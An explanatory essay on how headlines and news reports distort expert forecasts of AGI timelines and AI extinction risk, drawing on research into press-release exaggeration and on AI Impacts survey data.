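# Headline distortion of expert AI forecasts and its effect on public beliefs about risk

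## What an expert AI forecast says and how a headline can change it

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) make public forecasts mainly about when AI will match people at nearly all mental work and how likely it is to cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers. A forecast here means a statement of how likely a defined event is, or when it will happen, that includes the uncertainty. Most people see only a headline, a repost or a chatbot's summary of the forecast, and shortening it that much can change its content. Distortion means a change in what a forecast says, in either direction, between the expert's wording and the version that reaches the reader.

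Some expert AI forecasts are alarming even when reported accurately. To study how distortion affects public beliefs about risk, researchers therefore need to know what the complete forecast contained, so they can tell whether a headline changed the forecast or accurately reported an alarming one.

### The six parts of a complete forecast

A complete forecast has six parts: the event as the forecaster defines it, the condition under which the probability holds, the time horizon, the probability or distribution, the person or group whose view it is, and how they reached it. One sentence can include all six, as in this invented example: "Going on her own reading and no formal model, a computer scientist gives a 20% chance that, if someone builds superintelligence, it will cause human extinction within ten years." That sentence has 29 words. A headline writer has perhaps ten, so must leave out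 some of the parts.

The event in a forecast can be hard to define. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, but exact definitions vary. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and argue that definitions tend to suit the business interests of whoever is trying to build AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A system could meet Field's definition without meeting OpenAI's, so two experts can both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and still disagree about what the world will look like that year.

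People have used the term "AGI" more loosely as the technology has improved. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) describes how the term began in technical papers and how its meaning has since slipped. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. An expert who expects AGI in the 2030s under a strict definition has no reason to change that forecast because of those remarks.

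Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Forecasts of disaster usually concern AI at or near that level, and are informally called p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that people survive but can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future, possibly while living in comfort. Someone who thinks disempowerment likely and extinction unlikely could honestly give a high or a low p(doom), depending on whether they count disempowerment.

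The condition and the horizon vary just as much. Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several meanings of the term, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after AGI or superintelligence, if it comes. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different endpoints, conditions or horizons cannot be combined directly. Journalists still put them side by side. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% next to Elon Musk's figure of around 20%, though it first explains that people mean different things by "doom".

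A conditional probability is one that holds only if something else happens first. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, and a 40% chance that someone does. If the catastrophe cannot happen any other way, then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Both 50% and 20% correctly describe this person's view, as long as the 50% is reported with its "if". Survey designers often build the condition into the question. In an older expert survey, posted again in 2025 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, respondents had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and then judge its long-run effect. The figure for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" was 18%. That is the chance of catastrophe if such machines exist, and it doesn't account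 for how likely they are to exist.

Estimates in the same survey varied by group. The two "theoretical" groups put the probability of that outcome at 18% and 24%, while the two "technical" groups put it at 6% and 8%. "Experts say 18%" is accurate for the pooled answers but describes the technical groups poorly.

Headlines most easily leave out how the forecaster arrived at the number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) as a subjective probability and notes that no standard method exists for calculating it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", and Axios quoted this remark directly after the figure. Forecast dates can have a more formal basis, such as a computer model. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures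 Project, a group that models AI progress, separates the output of the group's computer model from its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts. One member, Eli Lifland, expected the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model's date. A reporter who attributed the model's date to Lifland would misreport his forecast.

### One forecast of a date, three headlines

Take an invented forecast for the arrival of AGI, made at the end of 2026.

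| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 5% a year | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | |

The whole table is the distribution. Its mode, or modal forecast, is the most likely year, 2027. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Here that is the end of 2030, when the running total reaches 50%. The two dates are more than three years apart, even though they summarize the same person's beliefs on the same day. The probability peaks early and then declines slowly, with a quarter of it falling after 2035, including the possibility that AGI never comes.

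The mean, or ordinary average, doesn't work here. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains that if "never" has any probability, the mean is infinite or undefined because that outcome has no date to average. A forecaster can instead calculate a conditional mean, which averages only the outcomes in which AGI does arrive. In the example, however, averaging only the years to 2035 gives a date in the spring of 2030, well before the median, because it leaves out the slowest quarter of the outcomes.

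Three headlines that an editor might put on this forecast:

- "AGI will arrive in 2027, expert predicts"
- "AGI as likely as not by the end of 2030, expert says"
- "AGI may never arrive, expert admits"

Only the headline about 2030 is faithful. It leaves out the early peak and the long tail, but it pairs the probability with the right date, and the forecaster would agree with it. The 2027 headline is wrong, since the forecaster sees an 82% chance that AGI will *not* arrive that year. "Expert names 2027 as likeliest year for AGI" would be literally true, but without the 18% figure it would probably still mislead many readers in the same way. The problem with the headline about "never" is subtler. The forecaster does include that outcome in the last 25%, without saying how much of the 25% it takes up, but the headline omits the forecaster's 75% chance of AGI by 2035.

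Later coverage can cause worse confusion. Suppose one newspaper reports the mode of an expert's forecast, and a year later another asks the expert for an update and prints the median. The expert will seem to have moved the date for AGI from 2027 to the end of 2030, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

### One survey, several true numbers and a false one

In a survey, each respondent gives a probability, and someone then summarises the answers. Suppose nine experts are asked "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" and answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50%.

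The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by nine, 108 ÷ 9 = 12%. Four of the nine respondents, or 44%, give a probability of at least 10%. All three figures are accurate, but they leave different impressions. Without the respondent who said 50%, the mean falls to about 7%, while the median stays at 5%. Both are fair summaries, but readers need to know which one they are seeing, because the median shows what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean counts every respondent's concern.

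The mean can sound more or less alarming than the median. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, respondents estimated how likely it was that machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions would follow human-level machine intelligence within two years and within 30 years. The median was 10% and the mean 19% for two years, while the median was 75% and the mean 62% for 30 years. A few answers far from the rest can shift the mean, raising it when most answers are low and lowering it when most are high.

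The headline "5% of experts expect extinction" misreports the nine answers. The 5% in the results is the probability that the middle respondent gave, not a share of experts. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", none of these experts expect extinction, because the highest answer is 50%. The headline also implies that the other 95% aren't worried, when eight of the nine put the risk above zero. The reverse error is to report a share of experts as a probability, as when "44% of experts give at least a 10% chance" is carelessly shortened to "a 44% chance".

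### The alterations

The examples give a short list of ways in which a forecast changes on its way to the reader:

- dropping the condition, so that "50% if someone builds superintelligence" becomes "50%"
- turning a distribution into one date
- swapping one statistic for another, such as the mode for the median
- confusing a share of experts with a probability
- changing the outcome, as when "lose control" becomes "die"
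- changing the horizon, so that "this century" becomes "soon" or disappears
- changing the speaker, as when one researcher becomes "scientists"

Real headlines often combine several distortions. In May 2023 the *Independent* ran *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (Cuthbertson, 2023), an article about a podcast interview with Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, but by then ran a separate non-profit. In the article, Cuthbertson gives Christiano's real job and explains that the "50/50 chance of doom" applies once AI reaches human cognitive capacity, but the headline omits both facts. It therefore presents a conditional forecast as unconditional, and readers could easily take "ChatGPT creator" to mean OpenAI or its chief executive.

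News reports can repeat the same probability but describe the outcome differently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is often cited for a figure of 10–25%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) describes it as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity", while the same outlet's 2026 explainer on p(doom) describes it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) quotes Amodei as having put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly". Things could go really, really badly without humanity being destroyed, so a reader who saw only the 2024 wording would imagine a narrower and deadlier event than one who saw Amodei's quoted words.

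Sometimes a headline distorts a forecast through the choice of survey question, without altering any figure. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has asked both when machines could do every task and when they could fill every occupation. Its paper *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the task figures have circulated far more widely, and that the lack of one headline result left room for selective interpretation. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained of other distortions. It said several newspapers had treated its scenario *AI 2027* as a confident prediction for 2027, compared an old mode with a newer figure of a different kind, and attributed a projection based on Lifland's settings to a colleague.

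### Simplifying, exaggerating, playing down

A headline can omit details without distorting a forecast. "Even chance of AGI by 2030" is a harmless simplification because it doesn't mislead readers about anything it covers. A useful test is to ask whether the forecaster would accept a bet on the shorter version's terms. The forecaster in the invented date example would take an even bet on AGI by the end of 2030 but refuse one on AGI in 2027.

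Exaggeration is distortion that makes a claim stronger, more certain or more widely held than it is in the source, or makes the predicted event seem sooner. Playing down is distortion in the opposite direction, and several of the alterations can do either. For example, dropping the condition from a 50% conditional forecast raises the apparent risk, while adding a condition to an overall forecast lowers it. A writer who turns the overall 20% in the earlier calculation into "even if we build superintelligence, the risk is only 20%" has cut that forecaster's conditional estimate by more than half.

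"Non-zero" is probably the neatest way to play down a forecast, because it is always true. Fortune (2023) opened its story on the same Christiano interview with a warning of a "non-zero chance" that AI could take control of humanity and even annihilate it. The phrase fits a 50/50 estimate, but it would also fit one in a million. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The Axios explainer published that week began with AI researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of it. That opening kept the outcome and the time frame but left out the number, which was the news.

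Axios's other article that month reported Hubinger's view with the name, the event, the decade and the "over 10%" all included. It also kept the condition when it quoted Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", Christiano expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die. This is frightening but not exaggerated. Axios observed that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Readers may well misjudge what kind of number this is. But if the forecaster's own words make them more worried, an experiment that records their reaction measures the effect of the forecast, not of any distortion.

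## Where exaggeration enters between a research source and a news story

A group at Cardiff University followed claims in health news from research papers through press releases and into newspapers. It found that much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which scientists normally approve before they go out. News about AI forecasts has been studied much less closely. Readers tend to blame the reporter when a headline overstates what an expert thinks, but for AI forecasts, the evidence on whether the reporter is at fault consists of scattered individual cases.

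### Scoring the same claim three times

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, started with 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 on research relevant to human health. They found the journal article behind each release and 668 news stories about the same research, then scored how strongly each text put its claim. For claims about causes, the scale had seven levels. The lowest two were no claim at all and a statement that two things are unrelated. The other five, in the group's own example of wine and cancer, go up like this:

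- wine "is associated with" cancer
- wine is "linked to" cancer
- wine "might increase" the risk
- wine "can increase" the risk
- wine "increases" the risk

The coders used the journal article as the baseline. If it reported an association and a newspaper wrote that wine increases the risk of cancer, they counted the newspaper's claim as exaggerated and checked whether the press release had already claimed causation. They ran this analysis only on observational research, which finds correlations and can rarely establish causes.

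The coders rated advice on a separate scale, from none, through hints, to direct instructions to the reader. For research on animals, cells or simulations, they used another scale to record whether the text presented the result as being about people. Coding one set of article, release and news stories took three to four hours.

"Exaggerated" here means stronger than the journal article, which may itself be stronger than the evidence. If a scientist overclaims in the article and everyone downstream copies it faithfully, the coders record no exaggeration. The measure could therefore miss a good deal of it. Silicon Canals reported on an August 2026 study of 194,631 social science articles that each relied on data from a single point in time. Such data can't show what causes what, but 46.3% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract. Those aren't health papers, but Sumner and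 colleagues expected the same problem in their own sample and described their rates as probable underestimates.

Forty percent of the press releases gave more direct advice than the research article, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% went further in applying non-human results to people. News stories tended to follow the releases. When a release inflated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

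Sumner and colleagues also gave that comparison as an odds ratio, which is easy to misreport. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At 81% the odds are a little over 4 to 1, and at 18% they are between 1 to 4 and 1 to 5. The ratio of the two is about 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 51. Exaggerated news was about four and a half times as common after an exaggerated release, not 20 times. The odds ratios for advice and for animal research were 6.5 and 56.

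### What later studies confirmed

The Cardiff group repeated the exercise twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered 534 releases from leading journals, including the *Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covered 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the same 20 universities as the original study, this time with two people coding everything. A separate team, Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), examined 129 releases from Dutch universities and university medical centres in *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("exaggerated health news").

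| Study | Type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after a faithful release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 (UK universities) | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Animal to human | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Sumner and colleagues, 2016 (journals) | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Cause | 21% | 80% | 26% |
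| Bratton and colleagues, 2019 (UK universities) | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| | Cause | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| | Animal to human | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Schat and colleagues, 2018 (Dutch universities) | Conclusion or cause | 20% | 92% | 6% |

The figures for causal claims vary little between studies, and they allow a rough estimate of where the exaggeration began. In the 2014 sample, about seven in ten of the news stories with an inflated causal claim followed a press release that had already inflated it. In the other three in ten, the inflation came after the release, so newsrooms were also responsible for some of it.

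The result for advice did not hold in 2019, when news stories exaggerated advice slightly more often after a faithful release than after an exaggerated one. Bratton and colleagues suspected that their definition of exaggerated advice was the problem. It was meant to catch press officers who, for example, told people to eat more chocolate because a study linked it to a lower risk of disease. But a responsible press officer might instead add that people shouldn't overindulge, and the coders would also score this as exaggerated advice because the journal article doesn't contain it.

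A similar worry applies to the seven-level causal scale, which is based on logic rather than on how readers understand the words. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused the other. Readers reliably distinguished only three strengths: "increases", "can increase", and a bottom group of phrases they treated as roughly equivalent, including "might cause", "linked" and "associated with". So a press officer who changes "associated with" to "might increase" moves up two levels on the scale but probably leaves readers with the same belief. When the Cardiff group reanalysed the 2014 data without counting changes inside the bottom group, the exaggeration rates necessarily fell, but the link between release and news remained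 strong.

Even a text that is faithful to the paper can leave readers with a causal claim that neither one makes. In experiments reported in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023), people who read that X "is associated with an increased risk of" Y took it to mean that X causes Y.

In 2014, Sumner and colleagues held scientists mostly responsible for exaggeration on the research side, because university press officers draft releases with them and need their approval. The 2016 results complicate this. Scientists are usually less involved in journal press releases than in university ones, yet the journal releases exaggerated less. If scientists were restraining press officers, the university releases should have exaggerated less. Perhaps universities compete harder for attention. *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu,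 Wang and colleagues, 2020) found the same difference at a much larger scale, using software to compare 16,431 pairs of releases and papers. It found that 22% of the releases presented a correlation as a cause, and that universities did this one and a half times as often as journals.

Exaggeration at the source can also decrease. The rate at which UK university press releases presented animal results as human ones fell from 36% to 21% between the two Cardiff samples. Most of the universities signed an agreement in that period to be open about animal research, including in press releases. Bratton and colleagues thought this was the likely reason for the fall, since a press officer who has to mention the animals finds it harder to imply that the study was done on people.

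Journalists sometimes weaken claims, too. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) compares 1.1 million pairs of matching findings from papers and news, scored by trained language software. Journalists tended to report findings from a paper's abstract with less certainty and strength than the scientists had, and findings from the limitations section with more. A hand-coded study that checks only for exaggeration can't detect the weakened claims.

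### Why the release may not be the cause

The researchers in these studies collected texts after publication and counted how often exaggeration appeared in both the press release and the news story. Reporters may well copy it from the release, but other factors could also explain the pattern, and none of the researchers changed a press release to test its effect.

The exaggeration might start in the paper itself. Suppose a study of stress and drinking has a dramatic result and a discussion section that strongly implies stress causes drinking. A press officer and a reporter could read the paper independently and both write that stress makes people drink. The scientist could also be the common source, by giving the same exaggerated account to the press office and a newspaper. In both cases, exaggeration in the press release would predict exaggeration in the news without causing it, so a more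 careful release would not change the coverage.

Sumner and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility, and point out that quotations and study details from releases turn up in the news. That is good evidence that reporters use the releases, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect. An odds ratio of 20 doesn't measure how much exaggeration would vanish if every release were accurate. A randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, later tested changes to the releases, and the proportion of news headlines that matched the evidence rose only from 52% to 56%.

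### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

In 2014, Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerating a press release helps it get news coverage, the obvious motive for doing so. Among releases with causal claims, 57% of the exaggerated ones got at least one news story, against 50% of the others. The differences for advice and animal research were the same size, and none was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues found no significant differences either. Among journal releases, those with exaggerated advice were covered less often than the others, 34% against 53%.

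"No detectable effect" is a fair summary of each study, but a modest effect could have gone undetected. The confidence interval for causal claims in 2014 ran from 9 percentage points less coverage to 22 points more, and a 22-point increase would matter to a press office. The three Cardiff studies include eight such comparisons, and exaggerated releases did at least slightly better in seven of them. In the Dutch sample, exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to make the news, a statistically significant difference (confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04). Bratton and colleagues could not tell whether the discrepancy came from the country, the year or something else.

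These comparisons have the same weakness as the others, which is that press officers may exaggerate most when a study is dull. In that case, exaggeration has helped even if the exaggerated release does no better than a plain one. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Trainee journalists chose between press releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected their choices. When asked for their reasons, the trainees mostly mentioned the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

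Exaggeration may bring a little more coverage, but probably much less than the people who exaggerate expect. If coverage depends mainly on the topic, an expert who gives a 10% chance of human extinction has little reason to overstate that figure.

### Forecasts that have no press release

None of the Cardiff studies covered AI forecasts, which usually reach reporters by a different route. When a university releases a paper, a press officer summarises it and a reporter reads the summary. An AI researcher is more likely to give a probability on a podcast, in a blog post, in an open letter or on social media, where reporters and the public see it at the same time.

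Scientists in general now reach the public directly. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, checked 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019 and found that 27.5% were mentioned on Twitter but only 3.3% in mainstream outlets. They also identified 477,000 scientists who posted about papers, and found that most of these scientists' reposts came from members of the public. Yang and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this and suggest that scientists' own norms and concern for their reputations may partly replace the checks that journalists provide. But they did not measure whether the posts were accurate. Their data also covers only mentions of papers, and a number given on a podcast often has no paper behind it.

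Without a paper, the Cardiff method has no baseline. A recording or transcript can serve instead, and is in some ways easier to code, since "50%" is less open to interpretation than "linked to". Coders could check which of the six parts of a forecast survive in the news story. In the *Independent*'s 2023 story about Christiano, for example, only the headline dropped the condition, so the newspaper introduced the exaggeration, quite possibly after the reporter had finished. *Claims of causality in health news* notes that sub-editors normally write the headlines and journalists the stories. The 2014 coding scheme would have missed the difference between the headline and the story because it treated a story's title and opening sentences as a single statement.

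A transcript is a less reliable baseline for measuring exaggeration than a paper. People talk more loosely than they write, and the same person may give one version of a forecast on a podcast and a more careful one in an essay a month later. Coders who compare a headline with the essay will find more exaggeration than coders who compare it with the podcast, so researchers have to decide which version counts as the forecast before coding begins.

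Without a press officer, there is one fewer person who might exaggerate, but also nobody whose job is to check what the expert meant. The expert takes on the press officer's job too, sometimes with a company to promote. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) traces a good deal of AI hype to the field's own researchers and developers, and notes that critics of the technology also describe it in magical or superhuman terms. One of its examples is Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, comparing the company's game-playing program AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien. It also reports researchers' complaints that the nuances of their work get lost once it leaves the lab, which can happen even in a story that a researcher has exaggerated.

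*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites an analysis of 30 years of US and UK coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. A careless press release in health news affects a few stories about one study, but if a prominent AI researcher is careless about a forecast's conditions or date, the error can end up in much of what the public reads on the subject.

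We can therefore learn almost nothing from the percentages in the table about how often AI forecasts get exaggerated. Reporters probably also tend to keep the strength of the claim they are given when they cover AI forecasts, and the tendency may even be stronger there, because they can check a press release against the paper but have nothing to check a personal probability against. When an AI forecast comes with a full report, as with AI Impacts' surveys or *AI 2027*, researchers could use the Cardiff method almost unchanged.

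### The perceptron, 1958

Two famous stories from the early decades of AI show how hard it can be to tell who exaggerated. In July 1958 the US Navy invited reporters in Washington to see the work of Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell psychologist. He was designing the perceptron, an early neural network, which is a system that learns to sort images by adjusting the connections between simple units. The machine didn't exist yet, so Rosenblatt demonstrated the idea on an ordinary IBM computer. After about 50 attempts, the computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

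On 8 July the *New York Times* ran an agency report of the event, headlined "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". According to its first sentence, the Navy expected the finished computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." Five days later the paper ran another story, titled "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The machine Rosenblatt eventually built was the size of a room and had a grid of 400 light sensors.

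The newspaper appears to have exaggerated, but the agency report also attributes some very large claims to Rosenblatt, who later compared the press coverage to the work of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". According to the report, he said that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that it would in principle be possible to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence.

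"In principle possible" is a much weaker claim than "expects", and the story opens with the stronger version. On the Cardiff scale, that is roughly the move from "can" to "will". The agency's reporter may have made the change, or a Navy official may have made it aloud or in a handout. The news report alone doesn't show who did, which is why Sumner and colleagues needed the press releases as well. In either case, the newspaper didn't invent the idea of self-reproducing, conscious machines, because Rosenblatt had already brought it up at a demonstration of a machine telling left from right.

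### Minsky in *Life*, 1970

The second story was based on interviews, not a press event. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) wrote about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and about where such machines might lead. The best-known passage quotes Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Minsky reportedly disputed the quotation later.

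There are reasons to distrust Darrach's article. He misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". When Shakey stops in front of a platform, he decides that it is thinking the same thing he is. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), who include one of the project's leaders in 1970, write in *Shakey* that the robot could perceive its world, plan how to reach a goal and act on the plan. They call this revolutionary, and it was, but it did not make Shakey a person. The magazine's editors do not seem to have toned down the story. Darrach promises a "fascinating and fearsome reality", and the contents page of Life (1970) keeps only "fearsome".

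However, a careless reporter can still quote someone correctly, and parts of the article count in Darrach's favour. By his account, a young scientist at the institute, not the magazine, introduced Shakey as "the first electronic person". He also checked Minsky's dates with other researchers and printed their doubts. Many thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common remark was "give us 15 years". A reporter who wanted only to make the forecast sound as near as possible would have left that out. Still, without a recording, which a podcast would have left, or a text in Minsky's own hand, there is no baseline for determining who inflated the forecast.

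The colleagues' answer is better evidence of what experts believed because it doesn't depend on one disputed quotation, though it still depends on Darrach's reporting. Fifteen years from 1970 was 1985, so their forecast was also badly wrong, and accurate reporting would not have changed that.

The quotation was still being used decades later in arguments about whether to believe AI forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, cited Darrach's article as an example of someone claiming that AI was "just around the corner". Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts partly because people kept raising the view that the field had a history of over-hype, and asked whether current predictions should be adjusted for it. If Minsky never gave that date, anyone who gives today's expert forecasts less weight because of it is correcting for a journalist's exaggeration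 from 1970.

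## How estimates of extinction risk are reported

AI Impacts publishes the questions and data from its surveys of AI researchers, so anyone can compare news coverage with the researchers' actual answers. Two widely repeated figures from these surveys are that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, and that researchers put the chance at 5%. Both figures come from real answers, but people left out parts of the question as they repeated them. A rebuttal of the first figure is about as misleading as the figure itself.

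### The questions behind the two figures

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. In October 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal and offered participants $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in October 2025, covering both surveys.

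For a general question in both surveys, all respondents had to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

AI Impacts also asked more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with different versions for different random groups. It asked one group how likely future AI advances are to cause that outcome, and another how likely human inability to control advanced AI is to cause it. In 2023 it introduced a third version, which was the first question with "within the next 100 years" added.

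| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median (mean), 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median (mean), 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming the machines exist | 559 | 5% (14%) | 2,704 | 5% (9%) | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 149 | 5% (15.7%) | 1,321 | 5% (16.2%) | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% (20.5%) | 661 | 10% (19.4%) | 51% |
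| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | | 655 | 5% (14.4%) | 41% |

The loss-of-control version covers only one way AI could cause the disaster, so its probability should be no higher than that of the version about AI advances in general. But the median for the loss-of-control version was twice as high in both years. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the random groups may have differed by chance, or that a specific story may feel more likely than a general one.

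A small difference in answers can produce such a gap. People tend to give round numbers, and if most answers near the middle are 5% or 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers 10% or more. In 2023, 47% did so for the general version and 51% for the loss-of-control version, a difference small enough to arise by chance. The headlines "Researchers see a 5% risk" and "Researchers see a 10% risk" would therefore describe nearly the same set of opinions here, even though the figures look far apart.

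### "Half of AI researchers"

By the spring of 2023, the technology critic Tristan Harris had made one of these results the main argument of a popular talk. According to his website, half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in *Time*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari referred to "over 700 top academics" in the *New York Times*.

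In May 2023, Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traced the 50% claim to the loss-of-control question in the 2022 survey. Of the 162 people who answered that question, 81 gave a probability of 10% or more, so "half" and "at least 10%" were both correct for that group.

Harris, Tegmark and Harari changed the claim in other ways. Harris kept the cause, loss of control, but left out disempowerment. Tegmark left out both, which turned the question into the more general one. This probably made his claim only slightly less accurate, since 47% of the people who were asked the general version in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10%. Harari cited roughly the number of people who took the survey, which was more than four times the number who answered the question he was reporting. All three wrote about AI researchers or academics in general, but the survey covered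 only authors from two conferences, and about one in six of them replied.

Dropping disempowerment is the most serious of these changes, because nobody can correct for it using the data. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team deliberately made the category broad enough to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. Some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Grace therefore can't say how much of the 10% refers to everyone dying, and she concedes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

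People who cited the figure often asked whether you would board an aeroplane if half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Sundin replied that there was no aeroplane yet, or even a blueprint, and that asking AI researchers about superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. This reply is less convincing now that AI has advanced so much, but the survey respondents had nothing comparable to the tests and records of similar aircraft on which engineers can base a crash estimate.

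### The 4% rebuttal

Sundin's main objection was that the question about extinction had a response rate of 4%. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted, which gives 3.8%. Most of the other 96% never saw the question, but readers would naturally conclude that these researchers had seen it and declined to answer.

Each invited researcher first decided whether to take the survey, which can bias the results because worried researchers may be keener to take part. AI Impacts then chose at random which version of the question each participant would get. This random assignment reduces the number of answers to each version without favouring any opinion, just as a pollster can question a random thousand voters instead of all of them.

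The response rate for the survey as a whole, 17%, is therefore a better figure for the question. A stricter calculation counts only the 559 people who answered the general question, which AI Impacts put to everyone, and gives 13%. Both figures are low enough to worry about, but they are higher than 4%. AI Impacts reports that in the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a regular question answered it.

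Sundin also calculated that 22% of the 738 participants answered the question and called this low, but most of the other 78% didn't have the chance to answer it.

The random allocation makes the estimate less precise. With 162 answers, the margin of error on "half" is about plus or minus eight percentage points, so the share among everyone who took the survey could plausibly have been anywhere from 42% to 58%. It would be fair to criticize anyone who relied heavily on the exact figure.

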